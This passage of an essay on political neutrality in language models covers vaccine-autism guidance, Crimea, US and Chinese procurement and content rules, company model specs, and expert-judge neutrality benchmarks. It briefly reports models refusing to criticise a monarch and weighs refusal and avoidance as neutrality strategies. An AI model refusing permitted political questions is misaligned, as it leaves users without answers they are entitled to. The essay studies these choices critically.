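The panel saw each verdict before giving an opinion and could have been persuaded by it. A combined average can also hide disagreement between the parties. If Democrats averaged 5.2 and Republicans 3.4 on the six-point scale, the combined average would be 4.3, which counts as agreement. A balanced panel also can't catch a mistake that both parties learned from the same source, as they might in Alden. Still, a political lean in the judge is unlikely to explain a gap as large as 22.5 points, though it could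 more easily explain the smaller gaps in Canada and Poland.

A model's fact-checking may also depend on things other than the claim. AlDahoul and Zaki (2026), in *From Leniency to Suspicion*, gave models the same post under profiles that differed only in the writer's job. One published post-training recipe made models more suspicious of line cooks than of executives, by less than a percentage point. None of the seven commercial models tested had this bias. The study did not vary the writer's party, but a developer could run the same test with party labels.

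Accurate answers also do little good if people don't believe them. *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports an experiment in which ChatGPT tried to talk people out of economic misconceptions and towards the view most economists hold. It was less persuasive when people had reason to think it was politically biased. Even a developer who cares only about accuracy therefore has a practical reason to care about seeming fair.

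### When an agency changes its page

Most people know political facts only through institutions. They learn the unemployment rate from a statistics office, a politician's conviction from a court and the safety of a vaccine from a health agency. Some of these facts exist because the institution declared them. For example, a court's verdict makes it true that a politician has been convicted. Other facts, such as whether the politician committed the crime, don't depend on what the institution declares, so it can be wrong about them.

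For years, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) stated on its website that studies had shown no link between vaccines and autism, Good Morning America reports. According to The Transmitter's *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*, the agency changed the page on 19 November 2025 to call the statement that vaccines do not cause autism "not an evidence-based claim", saying that studies had not ruled out that infant vaccines cause autism. Funk (2026) reports in *Cassidy Says He’ll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency’s Autism Statement* that by July 2026 the CDC had revised the wording again but still described the statement as not evidence-based.

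A developer could tell a model to follow the responsible agency when a parent asks whether vaccines cause autism. This rule is simple, outsiders can check it, and it keeps a private company from deciding medical questions. But it would have reversed the model's answer overnight when the agency changed its position. In other countries, it would make the model repeat whatever the health ministry published.

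The developer could instead have the model follow the wider research. A saved copy of the CDC's *Autism and Vaccines* page lists a 2014 analysis by Luke Taylor and two colleagues that combined studies of more than 1.2 million children. The odds of autism among vaccinated children were 0.99 times those among unvaccinated children, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.92 to 1.06. If 3% of unvaccinated children were autistic, the top of that range would correspond to about 3.2% of vaccinated children. Most of this research concerns the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine and the preservative thimerosal, so an accurate answer should mention which vaccines the researchers studied.

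The CDC's new sentence is correct in one sense, since no study can rule out an effect of every possible size. Alison Singer, president of the Autism Science Foundation, makes this point in a CNN report carried by The Atlanta Voice and calls the wording a common tactic for casting doubt on vaccines. By the same standard, nobody could state that bread doesn't cause autism. Repeating the CDC's sentence in an answer would still mislead readers, because they will take "not ruled out" to mean that the question is open.

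The remaining option is to report the conflict, but doing only that would be false balance. "The CDC and many scientists disagree" is true, but it leaves out why. The best answer probably starts with what the studies found. Since parents may well have seen the CDC's page, it would then mention that the CDC has described the question differently since November 2025 and did not base the change on a new study showing a link. If a parent asks for the CDC's position, the model should simply describe it. A model trained before the change would get that question wrong without retrieval.

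### Trusting a body and trusting its methods

A person can believe what an institution publishes because they trust the institution itself or because they trust its methods, such as having qualified staff review all the studies and answer criticism. Both kinds of trust lead to the same beliefs until the institution stops using those methods.

This seems to have happened at the CDC. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, told the *New York Times* that he had personally ordered the change, and the agency's group on developmental disabilities had no say in it, according to POZ. A reader who trusted the CDC's methods would have little reason to change their mind about vaccines. Seitz and Armour (2026) report in *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes* that Kennedy's own research had not produced evidence of a link by August 2026.

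The test should also apply to statements one likes. Fox News reports that the CDC now says health agencies spread the old statement to prevent vaccine hesitancy. If officials would have published it whatever the studies found, the old page was weak evidence too. But the studies would still be valid, and researchers in Denmark and elsewhere did several of the largest ones without needing the CDC's approval.

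Kennedy's supporters could object that the scientific journals have also abandoned good methods, and the new page includes the complaint that authorities ignored studies supporting a link. A model can't redo the research, but it can check whether scientists who had nothing to lose by finding a link also failed to find one, and whether others could replicate the supposedly ignored studies. A model that trusts methods still depends on institutions, but it depends on many of them and has a reason to stop trusting any that abandons good methods. The number of groups that did their own research matters, because copied reports add no evidence.

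### Which facts and which words

A developer who has settled which claims are true still has to decide which to include. The CBO estimated effects on jobs, poverty, prices and the federal deficit. If a model has room for only two of these, someone who cares most about the poor and someone who cares most about small businesses would pick different ones, even if they agreed on every number. The model can ask what the user wants to know, or use the same list of effects for every economic policy regardless of who proposed it, but evidence alone doesn't determine which effects belong on the list.

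Wording raises a similar problem. Americans who want more deportations tend to write "illegal immigrants", and those who want fewer tend to write "undocumented immigrants". Each side has a fair complaint about the other's term. Many of these immigrants have documents, such as passports, and lack only permission to stay. But "illegal" describes acts more naturally than people, and overstaying a visa is usually a civil violation in the United States, not a crime.

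Accuracy rules out some terms but leaves more than one to choose from. It would be false to call the whole group criminals, or to include in it people whom a court has allowed to stay while it considers their cases. A model could write "people living in the country without legal permission", which is longer and about as precise as ordinary language allows. It could also use whichever term the user used, which treats users alike but gives those who use different terms different descriptions of the same facts. In 2013 the Associated Press told its journalists to stop using "illegal immigrant" for a person but to keep "illegal immigration" for the act, and many conservatives saw that as taking a side.

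### How sure is sure enough

Should a model state a claim as fact if the evidence makes it 90% likely? In *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953), the philosopher Richard Rudner argued that such decisions always involve values. Evidence never makes a hypothesis certain, so a scientist who accepts one has judged the evidence strong enough. How strong it needs to be depends on how bad a mistake would be. Rudner wanted much more certainty that a drug contained no lethal dose of a toxic ingredient than that a batch of belt buckles had no defects. Philosophers call the chance of wrongly accepting or rejecting a hypothesis "inductive risk."

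In the simplest case, let *A* be the harm done by asserting the claim if it is false, and *B* the harm done by withholding it if it is true. With probability *p* that the claim is true, asserting it does an average harm of (1 − *p*)*A*, and withholding it does *pB*. Asserting is better when

*p* > *A* / (*A* + *B*).

Suppose a factory's smoke is 60% likely to be making its neighbours ill. The owner thinks a false accusation would be four times as bad as a missed warning, so the owner wants the model to state that the smoke is harmful only if the probability is at least 80%. The neighbours think a missed warning would be four times as bad as a false accusation, so their threshold is 20%. The neighbours therefore want the model to state that the smoke is harmful and the owner doesn't, although they agree about the evidence.

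The philosopher Richard Jeffrey replied to Rudner in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report the probability and let other people decide what to do. This is good advice for a chatbot, which can write "probably, though the evidence is far from conclusive" and has room to explain why. That answer would satisfy both the owner and the neighbours better than a flat yes or no.

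Reporting a probability doesn't remove values entirely. Rudner had pointed out that a scientist who reports a probability of 60% has accepted the hypothesis that it is 60%. Heather Douglas's *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) showed that scientists make similar choices earlier in research. Pathologists who examined the same slides of rat livers from a study of the chemical dioxin disagreed about which ones showed cancer. Counting the doubtful slides as cancer risks needless regulation, while not counting them risks people's health. The published tumour rate that a model reads already depends on which a pathologist chose.

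Douglas holds that values may help decide how much evidence is enough but may never take the place of evidence. A developer could reasonably require stronger evidence before its model accuses a living politician of a crime than before it gives the date of a speech, but the developer's dislike of the politician would not be a reason to believe the accusation. Neutrality of treatment also requires the same threshold for politicians of every party. A model with a high threshold for one party's scandals and a low one for another's could be very slanted while rarely stating anything false.

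### Whose is Crimea?

Russian forces took control of Crimea, a Ukrainian peninsula in the Black Sea, in February 2014. Russia declared it part of its own territory in March, after a referendum that Ukraine and most other governments rejected. Li and colleagues note that Russian media emphasise who controls territory, while Ukrainian media emphasise who has the legal right to it. Each can be right about what it emphasises and leave its readers with a partial answer. (When a model retrieves only one country's media, its own answers can shift the same way.)

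"Whose is Crimea?" combines several questions, and a model can answer most of them directly.

| Question | Answer | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Who controls it? | Russia, since 2014 | Who runs the police, courts and borders there |
| Who has legal title? | Ukraine, on the prevailing view of international law; Russia disputes this | Treaties, and the rule against taking territory by force |
| Whom do other governments recognise? | Mostly Ukraine; a few, such as North Korea's, recognise Russia | Official statements and votes |
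| Who ought to have it? | People disagree, partly about values | None that settles it |

Observation can establish who controls Crimea, and the Russian and Ukrainian governments would agree on the answer. In 2020 the European Court of Human Rights found that Russia had had effective control of Crimea since 27 February 2014. The court did not decide who held legal title.

Ukraine has a much stronger legal claim to Crimea than Russia does, and an answer that presented the two claims as equal would be a false balance. Russia argues that Crimea's people exercised a right to determine their own future, but it had accepted Ukraine's borders in a 1997 treaty, and the referendum took place while Russian troops held the peninsula. An accurate model should still not claim that an international court has settled who holds title to Crimea, because none has ruled directly on that question.

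Recognition is easier to check. In March 2014 the United Nations General Assembly affirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity by 100 votes to 11, with 58 abstentions. The vote was evidence of what governments thought, but it did not bind Russia. Recognition can also change without a change in title or control, for example if a government grants it in exchange for something else in a peace settlement.

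If the model has room for only one sentence, it could write "Crimea is legally part of Ukraine, but Russia has controlled it since 2014" or "Russia has controlled Crimea since 2014, though most countries regard it as Ukrainian". Both are accurate, but readers may notice which country comes first. "Whose" normally refers to ownership, and a stolen car still belongs to the person it was stolen from, which is some reason to start with legal ownership. A traveller who asks which country's officials will check her passport needs to hear about control first, but she also needs to know that entering through Russia breaks Ukrainian law.

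## Who sets the standard, and what weaker aims are available

An accurate one-sentence answer about Crimea can start with Ukraine's legal title or with Russia's control. A developer that wants consistent answers from its model has to write down a rule. Governments now write such rules too. Most of these rules use words like "neutral" and "objective" without specifying whether the words refer to a developer's motives, its treatment of users or the effects on readers.

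### The American order

*Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (Federal Register, 2025), an executive order President Trump signed on 23 July 2025, allows federal agencies to buy only language models that follow two principles. "Truth-seeking" is a standard of accuracy that requires models to answer factual questions truthfully and acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory. "Ideological neutrality" requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools" and forbids developers to "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" in the models' outputs.

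The word "intentionally" makes the rule mostly about what developers mean to do, so a developer whose model has an accidental political lean complies. Training that lean away is a deliberate political adjustment and therefore closer to what the rule forbids, although the administration would presumably welcome some such corrections.

The order exempts judgments that the user asked for or that are "readily accessible to the end user". Vendors can meet the second condition by disclosing a system prompt, specifications or test results. Gab could therefore argue that an agency may buy Arya if Gab discloses that it built Arya to be conservative, though Gab would have trouble showing that Arya is a nonpartisan tool.

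The order names only one ideology, "diversity, equity, and inclusion" (DEI), under which it lists concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. A vendor deciding which answers to check therefore has no example of bias in the opposite political direction. The order's defenders can reply that DEI is just an example, and that the incidents behind the order all involved it. One model, for instance, had changed the race or sex of popes and Vikings in its pictures. The two principles can also conflict. If an economist finds that banks reject equally qualified applicants at different rates by race and calls this systemic racism, a truthful summary of the paper has to include the concept.

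The White House Office of Management and Budget then told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, by the office's director (Vought, 2025), restates the neutrality principle without the words "such as DEI". Agencies must ask vendors for a usage policy, a summary of the model or its data, user guides and a way for users to report answers that break the principles. They may also ask for system prompts, the results of tests with paired political prompts, and any changes the developer made to comply with the rules of governments other than the US federal government.

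That last item could reveal the kind of influence the Oversight Board worried about when models refused to criticise Thailand's king. But it leaves out changes a developer made to please Washington. Hickok (2026) criticises the guidance for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for its weak review of existing contracts.

### From principle to contract

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that many agencies share, spent much of 2026 turning the principles into a contract clause. Its June draft barred contractors from embedding ideological judgments through "training data selection", further training, retrieval or system prompts, according to Venable's *GSA Proposes Revisions to Clause on Basic Safeguarding of Data* (2026). Under this wording, a developer like Tilde, which deleted Russian documents about war and LGBT subjects, might have had to defend each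 deletion, while a developer that kept thousands of propaganda scripts because it never looked for them would have had nothing to defend.

Contractors raised a more practical objection. The Coalition for Common Sense in Government Procurement's *Comments on Proposed GSA Clause, GSAR 552.239-7001* (2026) argued that firms that only use someone else's model, or build it into their own products, cannot guarantee its neutrality.

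The final clause took effect on 19 October 2026. It no longer bans partisan judgments, according to *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* (Will, 2026). Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have the model "prioritize accuracy, scientific inquiry, and objectivity". GSA has thus largely replaced a rule about neutrality with one about accuracy, which requires contractors to make an effort but not to guarantee a result.

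Neutrality is at issue again in the government's right to test models for bias, truthfulness, "unsolicited ideological content" and any other factor it chooses, and to suspend a model at any time. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, objects that people could understand "ideological content" very differently (Will, 2026, *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*). Suppose an official asks when Congress last raised the minimum wage. A model that adds that another rise is overdue is clearly giving an unsolicited opinion. But if it adds that inflation has since eroded the wage's value, some officials will see useful context and others a campaign message.

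The Pentagon followed with a memo dated 20 October. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that compliance with the White House's principles is mandatory, but that each part of the department can adapt the memo's templates to its own purchases. The Army and the Navy could therefore ask the same vendor for different evidence of neutrality.

### China's rules

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services*, in force since August 2023, require providers to uphold "core socialist values". Providers' models must not produce content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or damages the country's image. The measures also tell developers to improve the truth, accuracy, objectivity and diversity of their training data.

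*Basic Security Requirements for Generative AI Service* (2024), a technical document from China's cybersecurity standards committee, describes how to check this. Developers sample each source of text before using it and reject the source if more than 5% of the sample is illegal or harmful, which includes opposition to the socialist system. The finished model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions. It must also refuse no more than 5% of a second set, which includes acceptable questions about China's political system and history, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse everything political.

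The Chinese rules openly require developers to side with the Communist Party, and they regulate training data more directly than the American rules do. They also cover services offered to the public in mainland China, whereas an American company can avoid the federal rules by giving up federal contracts and still keep its other customers. Yet both governments ask for "objectivity", a requirement that constrains developers very little until someone decides who judges whether an answer is objective.

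### What the companies ask of their models

OpenAI's Model Spec is the company's public description of how its models should behave. In 2025 it required models to "assume an objective point of view" and to give each view attention in proportion to both its acceptance and its evidence. These can differ widely. If half the country wrongly believes that a fuel tax pays for politicians' pensions, that belief deserves half of the answer based on acceptance but almost none based on evidence.

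On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganised the document around five values, which *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* lists as faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. Neutrality is not among the five, but faithfulness, which OpenAI treats as the foundation, leads to something close to neutrality of treatment. A model that serves each user's purpose will write a speech for or against a higher minimum wage, depending on what the user asks for. Faithfulness gives less guidance when a user only wants to know what the government should do. In that case, honesty is a reason not to hide evidence, and respect for human agency is a reason not to push the user towards a conclusion.

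Anthropic's constitution for Claude (2026) compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, whose roles carry norms of "fairness, neutrality, and professional reticence". By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded terms and seldom volunteer opinions. It should also be able to argue for a position in terms that its supporters would accept. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should state the conclusion plainly.

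This approach combines neutrality of treatment with accuracy, and it needs a boundary between contested and settled questions. Anthropic's boundary resembles Dearden's epistemic criterion for teachers, because Claude is meant to be reticent mainly where informed, reasonable people disagree about values or the evidence is ambiguous. The comparison with a judge is imperfect because judges apply laws that other people wrote, and the losing party can appeal. Anthropic writes the constitution, trains Claude on it and decides whether Claude has followed it.

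### The regress

Any of these standards invites the question of who checked it. One can set out the problem like this:

1. To check whether a model is neutral, someone has to apply a standard.
2. An institution writes that standard.
3. The institution has an interest in some of the questions the standard covers.
4. Checking whether the standard is fair requires another standard, which another interested institution writes.
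5. Therefore nobody can show that a model is neutral by a standard that is itself beyond dispute.

The third premise is easy to support. The US government is judging the truthfulness of models that learned partly from its own output. Li and colleagues counted more English state media pages from the United States than from any other country. The US health secretary has changed what the CDC publishes about vaccines and autism. Under the GSA clause, an official who relied on the revised CDC page could mark a model down for stating plainly that vaccines do not cause autism. China's government writes both rules for models and scripts for newspapers. OpenAI and Anthropic have to please customers and regulators who disagree about politics.

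Fisher and colleagues suggest that government policies on competition and transparency have the advantage of being impartial. This is plausible for a rule requiring every developer to publish its system prompt, because the rule doesn't mention anyone's opinions. It is much less plausible for a rule that names one side's ideology or requires loyalty to a governing party.

The regress argument seems sound, but it doesn't rule out catching errors. The two traders who disagreed about the weight of a sack of grain had no scale that was beyond dispute, but they could still settle the matter with a third person's scale. Developers and governments can provide several ways to catch errors, though each has its limits.

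Outsiders can check published criteria for unequal rules, but not the instructions that a company gives its raters in private. For example, anyone can read the executive order and notice that it names DEI and no conservative counterpart. Publication doesn't make a rule fair, though, as China's measures show, and readers can't tell much from a phrase like "unsolicited ideological content" until officials apply it.

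Outside testing matters because the companies designed and ran their own bias tests. It can check whether a model follows the criteria, but it can't show that the criteria are good. For example, an outside laboratory could confirm that a Chinese chatbot upholds core socialist values, but this wouldn't show that upholding them is a good standard for neutrality.

A right to contest a judgement would help with mistakes that the people writing the standard didn't foresee. The executive order provides little of this. Vendors get a reasonable period to correct a fault before an agency ends the contract, and officials who use a model can report its answers. But the order creates no right enforceable against the government in court, though contractors keep their existing remedies under procurement law. A stronger version would require the agency to publish the answers it objected to, with its reasons,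 and let the vendor appeal to someone outside the agency.

Having several standard-setters helps only if they make different mistakes. Suppose each of three testers misses a real political lean 30% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three will miss it 0.3³ = 2.7% of the time. If they use the same questions and the same model as a grader, they could all miss it as much as 30% of the time. More testers also mean more false alarms. If each wrongly faults a fair model 10% of the time, at least one of three independent testers will do so 1 − 0.9³ = 27% of the time. Vendors and politicians could then choose whichever verdict suited them.

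### A panel of experts

Forum AI, a company that evaluates other companies' models, proposes that experts set the standard. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* (Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues, 2026) describes its method. Staff interview senior people from journalism, intelligence, law and other fields about real chatbot answers, and turn their reasoning into written rules. Other experts apply the rules to a sample of answers. Forum AI then adjusts an automated judge, built on a language model, until its verdicts match those experts' verdicts.

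The neutrality rules form a flowchart that begins with the type of request. If a user asks for a one-sided argument, writing it counts as neutral and refusing counts as a failure. If a question contains a false premise, the model has to correct it without overcorrecting. If a question is about what ought to happen, the model has to present the views fairly without steering the reader. The flowchart classifies each answer as "approximately neutral" or not, and Forum AI then classifies the failures by political lean.

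Two experts who judged about 160 answers separately had an agreement score of 0.72. The score is Krippendorff's alpha,

α = 1 − *D*ₒ / *D*ₑ,

where *D*ₒ is how often they disagreed and *D*ₑ is how often they would have disagreed by chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If about half of the verdicts were "neutral", chance would produce disagreement half the time, so a score of 0.72 means that the experts disagreed on about 0.28 × 0.5 = 14% of the answers. With so few answers, the 95% confidence interval runs from 0.60 to 0.83, or from about 20% disagreement down to 8.5%.

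The automated judge had an F1 score of 0.86 against the final expert verdicts, with a senior expert settling the disagreements. F1 combines precision *P* (how often the judge is right when it gives a verdict) and recall *R* (how many of the experts' verdicts of that kind it finds):

F1 = 2*PR* / (*P* + *R*).

Goldfarb and colleagues averaged these scores over both verdicts, weighting each verdict by how common it was. Recall averaged this way equals the share of answers on which the judge and the experts agreed. That share was also 0.86, so the judge differed from the experts on about 22 of 159 answers.

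These figures are respectable, but they show only that people and a program can apply Forum AI's rules consistently, not that the rules are neutral. If a panel in Alden followed the rule "an answer is neutral if it blames Brome for the battle", two experts could apply it with perfect agreement, and an automated judge could learn it quickly. Experts can also agree because they read the same newspapers or worked in the same professions. Goldfarb and colleagues acknowledge that expert consensus is not objective truth and that an equally qualified panel might have set a different standard.

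*NewsBench*, Forum AI's news test (Wilde, Fisher and colleagues, 2026), illustrates how much agreement depends on the wording of a rule. The experts' agreement on whether factual claims were true was only 0.39, far below their agreement on neutrality. They mostly disagreed about how strictly to read a claim, such as whether "most states" had openly criticised the UN Security Council. The flowchart presumably left them less room for such differences when they judged neutrality.

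*NewsBench* covers four models that were current in May 2026, using 3,135 requests.

| Model | Passed on neutrality | Direction of failures with a clear lean |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 left for each right |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 left for each right |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 left for each right |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 right for each left |

Claude Opus 4.7 had scored 95% on Anthropic's own test of even-handedness. Both results could be accurate, since Anthropic compared answers to mirrored requests and Forum AI judged each answer alone. The table can't show whether Gemini or Claude is more neutral, because the gap between them is less than one percentage point and the judge differs from the experts on about 14% of answers. The difference in direction between Grok and the others is far too large for ordinary errors to explain, although a judge with its own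 political lean could still distort the ratios.

Forum AI has interests too. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that companies can't credibly grade their own products and that regulators lack the expertise, which is a reason to hire a firm like theirs. To show that experts are necessary, they compared their judge with two that AI coding agents had built without expert help, and their judge agreed with experts about source quality much more closely. But Forum AI had tuned its judge to expert labels, which the agents never had, and the comparison did not cover neutrality.

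Forum AI also keeps its test questions private, which stops developers from training their models to pass the test. But outsiders can't see its full flowcharts either, so an unfair rule is harder to find.

Forum AI is also not fully independent of the other standard-setters. Its neutrality judge runs on Claude Opus 4.6, which is made by one of the companies Forum AI evaluates. Andrew Hall, who helped run the survey on perceived slant, and Jillian Fisher, who led the paper on approximating neutrality, both work with Forum AI. Even so, Fisher and colleagues count refusal as fair to all viewpoints, while a model fails under Forum AI's rules if it refuses to argue the side a user requested.

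### Eight weaker aims

Fisher and colleagues think full neutrality is impossible in theory, but they offer eight ways to approximate it. We can compare these by considering how the Alden model, trained only on the *Herald*, would respond under each when a user asks who fired first on the bridge.

| Approach | What the Alden model does | What happens to the gap in its data |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Declines to answer | Nothing, though the user is spared the *Herald*'s version |
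| Avoidance | Gives the date of the battle instead | Nothing, since the date is also the *Herald*'s |
| Reasonable pluralism | Presents both countries' cases | Nothing, so Brome's case comes from a hostile newspaper |
| Labelling an answer's bias | Blames Brome and adds a warning | The user learns of it, if whoever writes the warning knows |
| Uniform treatment of users | Blames Brome, whoever asks | Nothing |
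| Matching the user's views | Blames whichever country the user blames | Nothing, and the model argues Brome's side badly |
| Disclosing the system's bias | Blames Brome, under a notice that it read only the *Herald* | The user learns of it before asking |
| Diversity of models | Blames Brome, while a rival model blames Alden | The rival fills it, if it learned from other sources |

Refusal, avoidance, uniform treatment and matching the user's views affect only whether the model answers and which users get which answer. These aims can still be worthwhile. A chatbot that gave Democrats and Republicans different polling dates would be harmful even if its training corpus were good.

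Avoiding a question neutrally is harder than it looks. Fisher and colleagues imagine a user asking how much of a budget should go to schools. A model that replies that schools teach children from 5 to 18 avoids the question but annoys the user. If it replies that schools currently get 30%, some readers will take that fact as an endorsement. The figure also comes from a government's accounts, so a model that gives official facts instead of opinions may depend on institutions even more.

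Reasonable pluralism works well when the corpus contains good statements of each side's case. Where it doesn't, Fisher and colleagues mention combining the answers of several models with different biases. This could supply the missing case, but only if some of the models learned from text by people who hold that view. If all the models were trained on the same web crawl, their combined answer would omit the same things as their individual answers.

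Someone has to detect the bias in an answer before it can be labeled. Fisher and colleagues suggest that a model could examine its own answer, but warn that this might amplify the bias. The Alden model would find nothing wrong, because its answer would match everything it had learned about the battle. A separate classifier could do better if its makers had read the *Courier*, but none existed specifically for political bias when Fisher and colleagues wrote.

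Of the available approaches, disclosure about the whole system deals most directly with shaped data. Fisher and colleagues propose a "political nutrition label" that would report a model's leanings on several dimensions, such as economic and social policy. It would also list possible sources of bias, including the training data and the make-up of the teams that rated and tested the model. Because bias can vary by place, different countries and languages would have separate labels.

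Such a label would be much more useful if it gave quantities. A reader learns almost nothing from "trained on web data", but "of the Chinese documents that mention this leader, 24% share text with government scripts" would be a reason to look elsewhere for an opinion of that leader. Researchers could calculate this figure for CulturaX because the corpus is public. The GSA clause has a term, "fully open model", for models whose training data anyone can inspect, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*, an alert from the law firm Wiley. GSA uses the term only to relax some rules on foreign control, and the leading commercial models don't qualify.

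Even a good label does not change the model's answers. Fisher and colleagues cite research in which biased models influenced the political decisions of people who knew about the bias. Somebody also has to decide what goes on the label, which again raises the question of who sets the standard.

Diversity of models is the only one of the eight that could bring in evidence the Alden model lacks. It relies on users to consult more than one model and know how each leans. It also needs real differences in training data. Two companies can produce answers as different as those of Gab's Arya and an ordinary chatbot by training the same open model in opposite directions, but neither version would have information about the ferrymen that the other lacked.

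### Naming who stands behind a source

A chatbot that searches for information could also state who controls each source it uses. For example, it could write "Xinhua, China's state news agency, reports that the protest was small," which gives readers a reason for doubt that a link to Xinhua alone may not. The budget office's guidance lets agencies ask vendors for tools that cite sources or show where an answer came from, but doesn't require them to.

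This would help most with recent events, where an answer may rest on two or three articles. It would help little with what a model learned in pretraining, because the model usually can't trace a claim to particular documents. A developer could put the publisher's name at the top of every training document, so that the model learned which publishers tend to make which claims. But labels based on web addresses could miss most of the state-coordinated text that Waight and colleagues found in CulturaX, and would attribute a copied script to the blog that copied it.

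Someone also has to decide which outlets to label. Forum AI's judge marks a source as state-controlled if state control has compromised its editorial independence. Wilde and colleagues give RT, Xinhua and Al Jazeera as examples and exempt the BBC and NPR. Al Jazeera, which Qatar funds, would dispute that label. A correct label can also go out of date, as one did when State Media Monitor moved Voice of America's parent agency from independent to controlled.

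Readers may discount a labelled source too much. China's scripted article about heavy rain was apparently accurate, and a label doesn't show readers that Xinhua has more reason to mislead about protests than about the weather. A note describing the outlet's stake in the particular story would be more useful, but to write one, the model would have to understand the dispute.

### Comparing languages

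A developer can ask its model the same question in several languages and compare the answers. The budget office's guidance says agencies will sometimes need benchmarks that compare performance across languages. Waight and colleagues' studies suggest that such a comparison would be a good test for questions about governments that restrict the press. If a model calls a president corrupt in English and visionary in the president's own language, the developer knows to investigate, even if nobody on its staff can say which description is fairer.

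Comparing a model's answers across languages does not show which answers to change or by how much. Suppose raters score how favourable a model's answers about a leader are, and the average is 40 out of 100 in English and 70 in the national language. The developer could close the gap by moving both averages to 40, 55 or 70. Closing the gap can even make the answers less accurate, as Li and colleagues' experiment on disputed territories suggests.

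Comparing answers across languages also misses any error that appears in every language, such as the models' tendency to give American ages for childhood vaccines. Identical answers would be the wrong goal for vaccines, because schedules differ between countries.
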